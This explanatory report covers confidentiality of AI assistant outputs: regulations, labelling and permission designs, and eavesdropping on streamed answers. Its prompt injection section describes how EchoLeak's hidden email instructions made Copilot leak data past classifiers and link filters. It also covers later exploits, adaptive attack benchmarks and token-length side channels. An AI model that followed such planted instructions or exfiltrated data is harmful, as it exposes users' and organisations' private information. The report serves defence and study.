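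Provisions 5.2.2-2 and 5.2.5-4 guard against the customer as a possible attacker. The API controls protect a model against outsiders who might copy or corrupt it, and the check on outputs is meant to stop a user from working out how the model behaves or what it learned from. Both protect the developer and the people whose details are in the training data. Neither would help the fictional agency if its contractor showed one employee's answers to another.

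The deletion rule applies only when a contractor decommissions the assistant, which may never happen. If the agency ends its contract but the contractor keeps the same assistant running for ten other customers, 5.5.1-2 does not require the contractor to delete the agency's old answers. GSA's March draft, by contrast, required deletion when the contract ended. An agency that relies on the ETSI standard should add its own deletion date and define "applicable data" to include chat histories, logs and caches.

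The standard is also weak on suppliers. An operator that uses an external provider "shall" carry out a due diligence assessment, but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard. Contracts with cloud companies likewise "should" support compliance. In the invented case, the contractor could meet every "shall" requirement even if the model company, which has three million of the agency's answers in its logs, followed a different standard or none.

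Under the standard, operators "shall" tell users, in an accessible way, where and how the system will use, access and store their data, including whether employees or partners review it. This doesn't limit who may read an answer, but it gives a buyer a written statement to compare with what the operator does. A separate specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with the standard as a whole.

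### What Article 15 of the AI Act protects

Article 15 of the AI Act is law, but it covers only high-risk AI systems. These include systems that decide university admissions or evaluate creditworthiness, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The fictional agency's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk when it looks up late suppliers, but it probably would if the agency used it to rank job applicants. The duty rests mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

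*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Its fifth paragraph requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". This protects the integrity of outputs, meaning that nobody changes them improperly. A hacker who raises an applicant's credit score has altered an output, but one who only copies the score has not.

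The paragraph also lists attacks that a provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate", including "confidentiality attacks". Nolte and colleagues explain that in machine-learning research this term means attempts to extract information about the training data or the model. Under that meaning, it covers getting a model to reveal a memorised medical record, but not stealing a file of the model's old answers.

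Article 15 can arguably be read more broadly. The EU's Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity to include protecting a system's users and other people affected by cyberthreats, and the AI Act accepts certification under that law as evidence of compliance with Article 15, so far as the certificate covers the article's requirements. Nolte and colleagues conclude from this that the same definition seems to apply to Article 15. If so, leaking the answers a user receives is a cybersecurity failure even if nobody has altered them. This is probably the better reading, because the article's first paragraph requires cybersecurity in general and its fifth adds particular threats. But the text gives a regulator little explicit support for this reading, and a buyer would be unwise to rely on it.

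The fourth paragraph covers accidents, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A bug that shows an applicant's assessment to a stranger is arguably such a fault. If so, the duty to prevent accidental leaks would be stricter than the duty to prevent deliberate ones, since Nolte and colleagues note that the fifth paragraph requires systems only to be "resilient". They suggest this is because providers have more control over their own mistakes than over attackers.

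The fifth paragraph also calls only for technical solutions, but many leaks of stored answers have organisational causes, such as an administrator with more access than the job requires or a former employee whose account still works. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to take technical and organisational measures to follow the system's instructions. The protection depends on what the provider puts in those instructions.

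CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing a narrow standard for Article 15. The May 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises an AI system's confidentiality, for instance by extracting or reconstructing training data, model parameters or system prompts. According to a note, such attacks exploit "observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces", so outputs are the route by which secrets leak. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity, such as securing the servers that hold chat logs, to other standards.

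This division makes sense for standards writers, because general rules for securing a database already exist and an AI version would largely repeat them. But buyers may see a certificate for "AI cybersecurity" and assume that it covers the logs, so they also need to ask for evidence of conventional security. The draft has no force yet, and the final text may differ. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the German edition, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public comment period.

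### When Article 15 applies

No provider has to meet Article 15 yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems less than a month beforehand. It did so mainly because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025.

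| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System already on the market and intended for public authorities | After a significant design change, and by 2 August 2030 in any case |

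Under the exemption for older systems, a company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies to private employers for years without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. If the company intended the tool for public authorities, it would have until August 2030 to comply. But AI products change often, and replacing the language model inside a tool could well count as a significant change and end the exemption. Buyers of an older system should ask the provider which date it thinks applies, and why.

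The 2026 regulation also makes a second way to comply more visible. A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting those of Article 15 if its declaration of conformity covers them. This route may protect outputs more than Article 15 does, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data that a product stores, transmits or otherwise processes, whether or not the data is personal, and that plainly includes an AI system's answers. However, the law mainly covers products, so an AI service that people use only through a website may fall outside it.

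A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind most AI assistants. The EU's voluntary code of practice for their developers deals with securing the models themselves. The European Parliament notes that following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

### Personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. The 2026 regulation restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from narrow provisions on matters such as using sensitive data to detect bias. For an answer about an identifiable person, the GDPR is the most useful European rule, because it protects the information whatever kind of software produced it.

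Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" technical and organisational security from both the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the fictional agency were in an EU country, it would normally be the controller and its contractor a processor, and the model company would usually be a further processor. All three would have to protect an answer that summarised a personnel file.

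The article covers the main ways an answer can reach the wrong reader. An organisation's security must take account of unauthorised disclosure and access, whether accidental or unlawful, for data it transmits, stores or otherwise processes. This includes a message on its way to the screen, a saved chat and a prompt in the model's memory. It also includes staff mistakes, which Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not clearly cover. The GDPR's examples of security measures include encryption, regular testing and the ability to ensure continuing confidentiality.

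It requires an organisation to weigh the risk to people against the state of the art and the cost, but does not prescribe a particular cipher or a maximum period for keeping logs. A tool that drafts disciplinary letters therefore needs stronger protection than one that books meeting rooms. Sorting answers by risk is difficult in a shared log. If one in ten of the invented agency's answers concerned an identifiable person, the model company's 30-day log would hold about 300,000 such answers among 2.7 million others. Protecting the whole log to the higher level would be simpler than finding them all.

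An answer can be personal data even if it is wrong. If the assistant invents a disciplinary record for a real employee, the false statement still relates to that person, and a colleague who reads it may believe it. Removing a name does not always make an answer anonymous, because "the only welder in the Lyon office" may still identify someone.

The GDPR also handles the end of a contract better than the ETSI standard does. A processor's contract must require it to delete or return the personal data, whichever the controller chooses, when its services end, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. This applies even if the processor goes on running the same system for others. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to meet Article 32. People who suffer damage can claim compensation even without a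 contract with the AI company.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with a matching duty of security. The UK government reminds users of its Code that they may have data protection duties when an AI system uses personal data, including pseudonymised data. The Code is voluntary, but a British operator must still secure the personal data in its assistant's answers.

### China's rules on inputs and usage records

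China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with six other government bodies, and they apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 11 requires these providers to protect users' inputs and "usage records". Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs and records that could identify a user, or unlawfully pass them to others.

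The article does not mention outputs, but a chat history is a record of use in the ordinary sense, and it normally contains the answers as well as the questions. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that the article protects only the questions. The word "unlawfully" limits the duty by leaving room for other laws that require a company to keep records or give them to the authorities. Users may therefore be better protected against the provider's staff or another company than against the state.

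The measures do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public. They would generally not cover a Chinese ministry's internal assistant, even if its answers were far more sensitive than those of a consumer chatbot. China's laws on personal information, data security and state secrets could still apply.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, adds detailed security requirements for generative AI services, covering training data, models and providers' safeguards. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so its legal status differs from that of the measures. Much of its material on outputs deals with whether a model generates content that Chinese rules prohibit. A service could do well on tests for such content and still let one customer read another's conversations, so those tests are poor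 evidence of confidentiality.

### Whom each rule protects

Three parties can have different interests in an AI answer. When a manager at an agency asks an assistant to summarise an employee's disciplinary file, the employee wants the contents kept private, the agency wants control of its records, and the developer doesn't want the answer to reveal how its model works.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Person the answer is about | Customer | Developer |
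|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Binding | Direct protection | Benefits from the same safeguards when answers contain personal data | Little |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Protection from altered results; from leaks only on a broad reading | The same | Protection against extraction of the model |
| CEN-CENELEC draft | No force | Protection if their details are in the training data | Little for stored answers | Main beneficiary on confidentiality |
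| UK Code and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Implied, as sensitive data | Implied, as sensitive data | Explicit, through API controls and checks on outputs |
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Advice | Some, through controls on queries | The same | Explicit |
| China's Interim Measures | Binding on public services | Mainly when that person is also the user | Explicit for users' inputs and records | Little |

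The specialised AI texts protect developers well because they focus on threats that ordinary security rules had missed, including copying a model through its answers. The GDPR, though older than today's chatbots, better protects the people whom those answers describe. ETSI says operators should support "affected entities" after a security incident, but its definition, carried over from the British Code, covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs. Taken literally, this excludes the employee in the disciplinary file, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

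A European customer has the least legal protection when an answer is commercially sensitive but contains no information about an identifiable person. The fictional agency's list of late suppliers would be an example if all the suppliers were companies. The GDPR would not protect it, and Article 15 would not apply to the assistant. The EU's trade secrets law might cover similar information held by a private company, but only if the company had taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An organisation in this position needs a contract that explicitly covers outputs, restricts who may read them and sets a date for deleting them.

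## Deciding who may see an answer and keeping the assistant from sending it elsewhere

A contract can limit an AI answer to authorised readers, but someone still has to work out who those readers are. A file usually has an owner who chose its label and permissions, whereas an answer has no such owner and may combine passages from a dozen files whose owners made different choices. The operator therefore needs a rule for labelling answers and a way to check each reader's permissions. It also needs defences against outsiders who try to make the assistant send them an answer meant for someone else.

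### How an answer gets its label

The simplest rule is to give an answer the highest label among its sources. The US rules for classified information come close to this. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage disclosure could do. Anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings forward to the new document. Under the marking rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a document that contains both Secret and Confidential information is Secret as a whole.

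Controlled unclassified information has categories instead of levels, so one document can need several markings. The eCFR rules require the banner at the top of a document to cover all the controlled information inside. An answer that draws on a tax record and a health record may therefore have to carry a marking for each. Combining records also reduces the number of people allowed to read the answer. If 200 people may open the tax record, 300 may open the health record and only 20 may open both, only those 20 may see an answer that combines the two.

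A label based on an answer's sources is often too high. Under the official rules for classified documents, a new document's marking depends on the information it contains, and each paragraph of the source normally has its own marking. An analyst who copies one unclassified paragraph from a Secret report therefore produces unclassified text. A language model blends its sources. Software can list the passages in the prompt but cannot easily tell which of them shaped a given sentence, so a cautious operator has to label the answer as if all of them did.

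The share of restricted answers rises quickly as the assistant uses more passages. Suppose 5 per cent of the passages in the fictional agency's files are restricted, and the assistant draws ten at random for each answer. The chance that all ten are unrestricted is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so about 40 per cent of answers, some 40,000 a day, would be restricted. With twenty passages per answer, the share would be 64 per cent. Real searches aren't random, and sensitive passages tend to cluster around certain subjects, so the true figure could be much lower, but using more passages per answer will still leave fewer answers that people can share.

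The classification rules have an even blunter fallback for database queries. If a system cannot determine the right marking for a result, the result takes the highest classification of anything in the database, with a warning that it may include less sensitive material. An assistant's answer resembles the result of such a query. If an agency applied the fallback to its assistant, one Secret file in the collection would make every answer Secret, including those that contain nothing sensitive.

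Officials are supposed to avoid this outcome. The executive order directs people who summarise classified material to prepare their summaries for the lowest classification level possible whenever practicable, and under the rules on controlled information, needless limits on access are contrary to the programme's goals. The order also directs officials to choose the lower level when in significant doubt, but that applies to the person who first classifies the information, so it doesn't allow an assistant to guess that a summary of a Secret source is harmless.

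The highest-label rule can also set a label too low. Suppose the agency's travel calendar shows three inspectors away next Tuesday, a hotel invoice names a town, and a public list shows one supplier there. None of the three records is sensitive, but an answer combining them reveals a surprise inspection. The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association that meets the usual standard for classification, and the marking rules call for clear instructions on when the combination becomes classified. An operator could write similar instructions for its assistant, such as restricting any answer that joins inspectors' travel to suppliers' addresses. This works only for combinations somebody thought of in advance, and an assistant that searches every file at once will find others.

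There is no official method for labelling AI answers. In a March 2026 notice, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees both sets of marking rules, confirmed that the existing rules apply to AI systems. It also prohibited agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into a system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to an environment that doesn't meet the required standards (ISOO, 2026). Because the fictional agency's assistant runs on a contractor's servers, the agency would have to settle whether controlled information may be entered at all before deciding how to label the answers.

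People sometimes forget to apply labels, and controlled information is still controlled without one, so an assistant that relies on labels alone will treat some protected files as free to share. Software can also fail to enforce labels. Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Copilot Chat, part of Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, had summarised emails labelled confidential despite rules meant to prevent it. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug affected the Sent and Draft folders but not inboxes, and Microsoft has deployed a fix. An operator should test whether its assistant enforces labels in every folder it can search.

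### Permissions that were always too broad

Most organisations rely more on file permissions than on labels to decide who may see an answer. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), security experts say the problem is that employees have permission to see too much. This oversharing usually predates the AI. For example, someone might open a folder to the whole organisation for a two-week project and leave it open for six years.

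Before assistants, an employee had to know that an overshared folder existed, or stumble on it. An assistant searches everything the employee can open and returns the relevant paragraph, so an innocent question such as "What is changing in my department next year?" may turn up a draft list of redundancies. The permissions are no worse than before, but the files are no longer protected by being hard to find.

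Many organisations appear to turn the assistant on before thoroughly reviewing who can see what. *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* (Schafer, 2026) cites a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK by the software company Syskit. Of those surveyed, 76 per cent said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools that read their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 per cent said they had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by another software company, CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

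A full review of an agency's files could take years. To reduce the risk sooner, the agency can search for the most exposed sensitive files, such as those that contain salaries or medical terms and are open to all staff. It can also block the assistant from whole collections until someone has checked them.

### One payroll question, three designs

An operator can enforce permissions by checking them before retrieval, filtering the finished answer, or giving each group of staff its own index, the searchable catalogue from which the assistant retrieves passages.

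Suppose a payroll clerk at the fictional agency asks why an employee's pay fell this month. Three files are relevant. The payslip, which the clerk may open, shows five days of unpaid leave. The pay policy is open to everyone. A disciplinary letter, which only the human resources (HR) conduct team may open, records that the five days were a suspension after a colleague's complaint.

| Design | What the model reads | What the clerk learns |
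|---|---|---|
| Permission check before retrieval | Payslip and policy | Five unpaid days |
| Filter on the finished answer | Payslip, policy and letter | Five unpaid days, and possibly the suspension and the complaint |
| Separate index for payroll staff | Whatever is in the payroll index | Five unpaid days, plus anything restricted that someone filed with payroll |

With a permission check, the software looks up what the clerk may open and leaves the letter out of the prompt, so the model can't reveal it. The software has to use the clerk's permissions, not those of the assistant's own account. It should also apply them before it ranks the results. If it picks the ten best matches first and then drops eight that the clerk may not see, the model gets only two passages and the answer will be poor.

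This design fails when the permissions are wrong. If an HR officer once saved a copy of the letter in a folder open to all payroll staff, the check will pass that copy. It will also pass a file that the clerk lost access to this morning if the index refreshes its permissions only at night. Search systems that follow links from one record to the next need more checks, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that tests authorisation at every step. The survey finds that such controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

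An access check is much easier to audit if the system records the reasons for its decision. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI inside companies, lists the minimum evidence: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting. With that record, an investigator can find out whether a user saw a particular document and which permission allowed it.

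Filtering the finished answer fails on the payroll question. The model reads the letter, and the filter has to catch anything the answer reveals from it. A filter that looks for the word "suspension" will miss "sent home for a week after a complaint". A filter strict enough to catch both will also block answers to the conduct team, who are entitled to the full story. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, identify the underlying problem for trained models, which is that a filter can check the text but cannot determine whether it came from data that this particular reader may not see.

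Using a language model as the filter helps, but it still makes too many errors. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system in which a model checked users' roles against their questions, the retrieved documents and the answers. The system made the right decision 85 per cent of the time on a synthetic set of roles, and its developers concluded that it was not ready to deploy. At that rate the agency would get 15,000 wrong decisions a day, some of them leaks and others refusals to people entitled to an answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found both kinds of error when models had to apply access rules to database questions, whether the researchers put the rules in the prompt, added a separate checking step or trained the model on them.

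Separate indexes protect the letter better. Even if its permissions are wrong, the clerk's search never touches the HR index. But everyone in a group can search everything in that group's index. If the payroll manager keeps a private note about the suspension among the payroll files, the clerk's assistant can find it, because the system checks only whether the clerk belongs to payroll. The pay policy must also be copied into every index, and each copy can go out of date.

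The permission check is the best foundation because it follows the rules that file owners have already set. Separate indexes are worth the extra work for a few collections, such as disciplinary files, where one wrong permission would do great harm. Adding a filter after either one gives a second chance to catch a mistake.

### When someone else will read the answer

So far the person asking has also been the only reader. If the payroll manager asks the assistant to draft an email to a supplier, checking only the manager's permissions isn't enough, because the supplier will read the email too. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check the permissions of everyone involved, including people copied in, before giving the model any content. If one recipient isn't allowed to see a file, the assistant asks the manager for explicit consent to use it, or leaves it out if the assistant sends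 messages without review.

This rule is severe for outside recipients, since a supplier usually isn't allowed to open any of the agency's files. The assistant would have to ask the manager about almost every file it used, and people who answer the same question all day stop reading it. As a compromise, the agency could approve certain collections in advance for certain recipients, such as order records for the supplier that placed them. The manager would then decide only the unusual cases.

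### Why a fine-tuned model cannot check permissions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of documents, such as an organisation's own files. It can teach a model the organisation's style and vocabulary better than retrieval can. But retrieval leaves each file intact, with its own list of permitted readers, whereas fine-tuning turns all the files into small adjustments to the same weights. All users share those weights, and no part of them corresponds to the disciplinary letter, so the organisation has no separate part to withhold from the clerk.

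Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an employee outside HR who uses a model trained on HR's pay policies. The model may reveal those policies in ordinary use, even if the employee isn't looking for them, and a paraphrase gives away the same information as the original text. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect a model, offers only limited protection. A confidential policy may run through hundreds of related documents, and hiding the influence of all of them would degrade the model too much for it to be useful.

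They solve this by controlling access to the whole model. A user may use it only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. They represent documents and users as two sets of points, with a line connecting each user to each document that user may open. A safe combination is a biclique, a group of documents and a group of users in which every user is connected to every document.

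Suppose the agency has 1,000 documents that all 10,000 employees may read and another 4,000 that only the 200 HR staff may read. It can safely train a model on the 1,000 documents for everyone, which gives 10 million lines, or one on all 5,000 documents for HR, which gives 1 million. The first model is better by line count, but HR would probably find the second far more useful. The largest biclique is also hard to compute in general, so the researchers propose a shortcut that tries each existing access list as a candidate group. Microsoft builds on this idea in Copilot Tuning, its service for training models on a customer's own data.

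The guarantee depends on permissions that can change after training. If HR later restricts one of the 1,000 documents, the agency has to withdraw the model from everyone who lost access or retrain it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions as an unsolved problem.

Other researchers are trying to build permission levels into a shared model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Permit* (2026) both change the model's internal calculations to steer it towards answers the user is allowed to see. This could become a useful extra layer of protection, but it only makes a leak less likely, and the restricted information is still in the weights. For now, an operator should keep restricted files out of training and use retrieval for them.

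### Prompt injection and the EchoLeak case

Even when a permission check works perfectly, an outsider can still make the assistant send information elsewhere. A model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to obey the operator and the user and to treat everything else as content, but the format doesn't enforce this distinction. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an email, web page or document, and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking the user's identity before retrieval doesn't prevent this, because the planted text can be in a document the user is allowed to read.

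An assistant can leak confidential data this way only if it can access that data, read text from outside and send data out. Many office assistants can do all three, since reading the user's files and email is what makes them useful.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as the first known prompt injection that could take data out of an AI product in commercial use. An outsider only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal material and follow those instructions. Private details then left the organisation when the employee's software displayed the answer, without the employee clicking anything. The flaw exposed any of that employee's messages and files that Copilot could access.

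The attack got past all of Microsoft's existing defences, which included a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links and a list of approved sites from which the software could load content. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and embedded images from outside content and adding options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. They also match each stage of the attack to controls in NIST's general catalogue, such as least privilege and boundary protection.

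The fix closed one route, but researchers have since found others. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have allowed the theft of Copilot data with a single click. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods, collectively called ReLeak, that need no click.

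### The defences, in order

Least privilege should come first, because it limits the damage even if every other defence fails. An assistant that summarises incoming email doesn't need access to payroll files, and one that answers questions about policy doesn't need to be able to send messages. Least privilege requires little beyond the initial setup, but permissions should depend on the task as well as the person, which many products don't yet make easy.

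Next, the operator should stop the software that displays answers from automatically loading images or link previews from outside sites, because a request for an image can carry data out. A list of approved sites is safer than a list of banned ones. The operator still has to check what each approved service can do, because EchoLeak got through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Employees lose some convenience, such as working links to outside pages. These blocks also don't stop the assistant from leaking data in a message it has permission to send.

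The next defence is to separate trusted from untrusted text. The simpler version marks outside text with tags and tells the model never to follow instructions inside them. This is easy to add and often works, but it still relies on the model that the attacker is trying to fool. In the stronger version, ordinary software outside the model enforces the separation. CaMeL, for example, fixes its plan from the user's request, so text it reads later cannot change the plan. However, Bhatt and colleagues show that private information can still leak in a reply that the plan allows.

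Requiring approval means that a person checks each outgoing message before the assistant sends it. If 2 per cent of the agency's 100,000 daily answers led to an outgoing message and each approval took 30 seconds, approvals would take about 17 hours a day in total, which is manageable across 10,000 staff. Approving all 100,000 answers would take more than 800 hours a day, and hardly anyone would read them properly. Even a careful reader can miss confidential information hidden in wording that looks harmless, so the approval screen should show the text, the recipients and the files the assistant used.

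Output filters come last, and include data-loss-prevention tools that scan text for patterns such as bank account numbers. These tools are good at catching accidental leaks, but poor at catching paraphrases and worse at catching deliberate disguise. They also raise many false alarms when leaks are rare. If 100 of the agency's 100,000 daily answers contained a leak, a filter that caught 95 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everything else would raise 1,094 alarms, of which 95 would be real. Someone would have to check every alarm, and each would create another copy of a possibly sensitive answer.

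### How well they hold up

Tests with a fixed set of attacks make defences look better than they are, since a real attacker can change an attack when it fails. In 2025, researchers tested twelve published defences against attacks that adapted, and the attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90 per cent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and examines whether newer models have solved the problem. There was reason to think so, because fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks people devised in a public competition had worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

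The Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which a model used software tools for a user while an automated attacker tried to make it take one unrelated action. The attacker could try up to 320 times per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model never took that action.

| Model under attack | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
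| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon held out for 150 attempts in every scenario when a weaker Gemini model attacked it, but in only 87 per cent of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A product that passes this year's test could therefore fail next year without changing, because attackers have better models.

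These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-run office assistant. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, and the unrelated actions were harmless, so a model was less likely to treat them as suspicious. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacker also saw the result of each attempt, whereas an outsider who emails the agency usually learns nothing from a failure. But that outsider could buy the same product, practise on it privately and send only the version that works.

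Defences outside the model have done better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces a policy on the actions an assistant may take. Progent cut the attack success rate from as much as 58 per cent, depending on the application, to about 2 to 4 per cent, and adapting the attack did not raise that rate on average. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand and tested only one fairly weak model. A search as persistent as the Google team's might find more successful attacks. Even at 2 per cent, an attacker who sent the same email to 10,000 people using such an assistant would succeed about 200 times.

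The stronger defences also make an assistant less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 33 needed extra computing. Most could not support tasks where the right action depends on what the assistant reads during the task. For example, an employee might ask the assistant to return a faulty part by following the steps on the supplier's form. Those steps are instructions from an outsider, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions would prevent the return.

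The fictional agency could avoid much of this conflict by splitting the work between two assistants. One could read outside email and fill in suppliers' forms but have no access to personnel or payroll files. The other could search those files for authorised staff but neither read outside messages nor send anything. Employees would sometimes have to copy information between the two by hand, but a planted email would reach only the assistant with access to little sensitive information.

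## Protecting an answer while it travels to the user

An assistant's answer has to cross networks that the agency doesn't control. TLS encryption hides the answer's text, but not the size and timing of the messages or which machines are exchanging them. Researchers have used those details to work out an answer's topic and sometimes guess its wording. An eavesdropper can also save the encrypted traffic and wait for a way to decrypt it.

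### What TLS leaves visible

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. The two machines agree on a cipher, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides work out a shared secret key, which they use to encrypt everything that follows. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study by two Microsoft researchers, give a simple rule for what encryption does to the size of a message:

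size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

Encryption adds a small, constant number of bytes to a message, so a message that is ten bytes longer before encryption is still ten bytes longer afterwards. Some ciphers round sizes up to a multiple of 16 bytes, but those most common on the web do not. This is normal behaviour for TLS, not a fault. The current version lets software add padding but doesn't require it.

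The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network. Routers need addresses to deliver traffic, so an eavesdropper on the fictional agency's office network could see that a particular laptop was connecting to the assistant. Between the contractor and the model company, all 10,000 employees' requests come from the contractor's servers, so an eavesdropper there would find it much harder to connect an answer with a person.

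Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model generates it so that the user can start reading. An eavesdropper can then observe up to 300 sizes and 299 time gaps for a 300-token answer, instead of the one total size and one waiting time of an answer sent whole.

### Turning message sizes into words

Suppose the assistant answers "Three suppliers missed their dates." and sends each token in a separate message, each with 100 bytes of fixed overhead. A space before a word usually counts as part of that word's token.

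| Token | Characters | Size on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | 105 bytes |
| suppliers | 10, with its space | 110 bytes |
| missed | 7, with its space | 107 bytes |
| their | 6, with its space | 106 bytes |
| dates | 6, with its space | 106 bytes |
| . | 1 | 101 bytes |

The eavesdropper sees only the last column. The smallest message is probably a punctuation mark, since almost no other token is a single character, which would make the overhead 100 bytes. Subtracting that from each message size gives token lengths of 5, 10, 7, 6, 6 and 1. Some services have sent the whole answer so far with every new token. The eavesdropper then subtracts the size of each message from the size of the next.

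The lengths alone don't reveal the sentence, because "Three employees failed their tests." has the same pattern. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculated in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) that even a short sentence with two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has at least 795,600 grammatical solutions.

The researchers narrowed the choice by training language models to translate token lengths into English. Their software split each sequence of lengths into rough sentences at the one-character tokens. One model guessed the opening segment, and another guessed each later segment using the previous guess as context. They trained the models on GPT-4's answers to about 570,000 general questions, which helped a great deal because assistants reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer. The table gives the results for 10,000 answers kept out of training.

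| Result | Opening segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess was on roughly the right topic | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Guess was very close in meaning | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Guess matched every character | 13.8% | 0.3% |

News reports of the attack usually gave the figures 55 and 29 per cent, which apply only to the opening segment. The test for "roughly the right topic" was also generous, since a guess that alcohol can harm "sleep patterns" counted as a success when the real answer said "liver function". On traffic captured from real services, the success rate for the opening topic ranged from 18 per cent for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, to 53 per cent for its marketplace of custom assistants.

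According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), the original form of the attack no longer works against several providers, because they have since added padding or grouped tokens together. But an eavesdropper can learn a good deal without recovering any words.

### Recognising a topic, and why rare topics are hard to find

McDonald and Bar Or attempted the easier task of identifying whether a conversation concerned one chosen topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each to 28 commercial models 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

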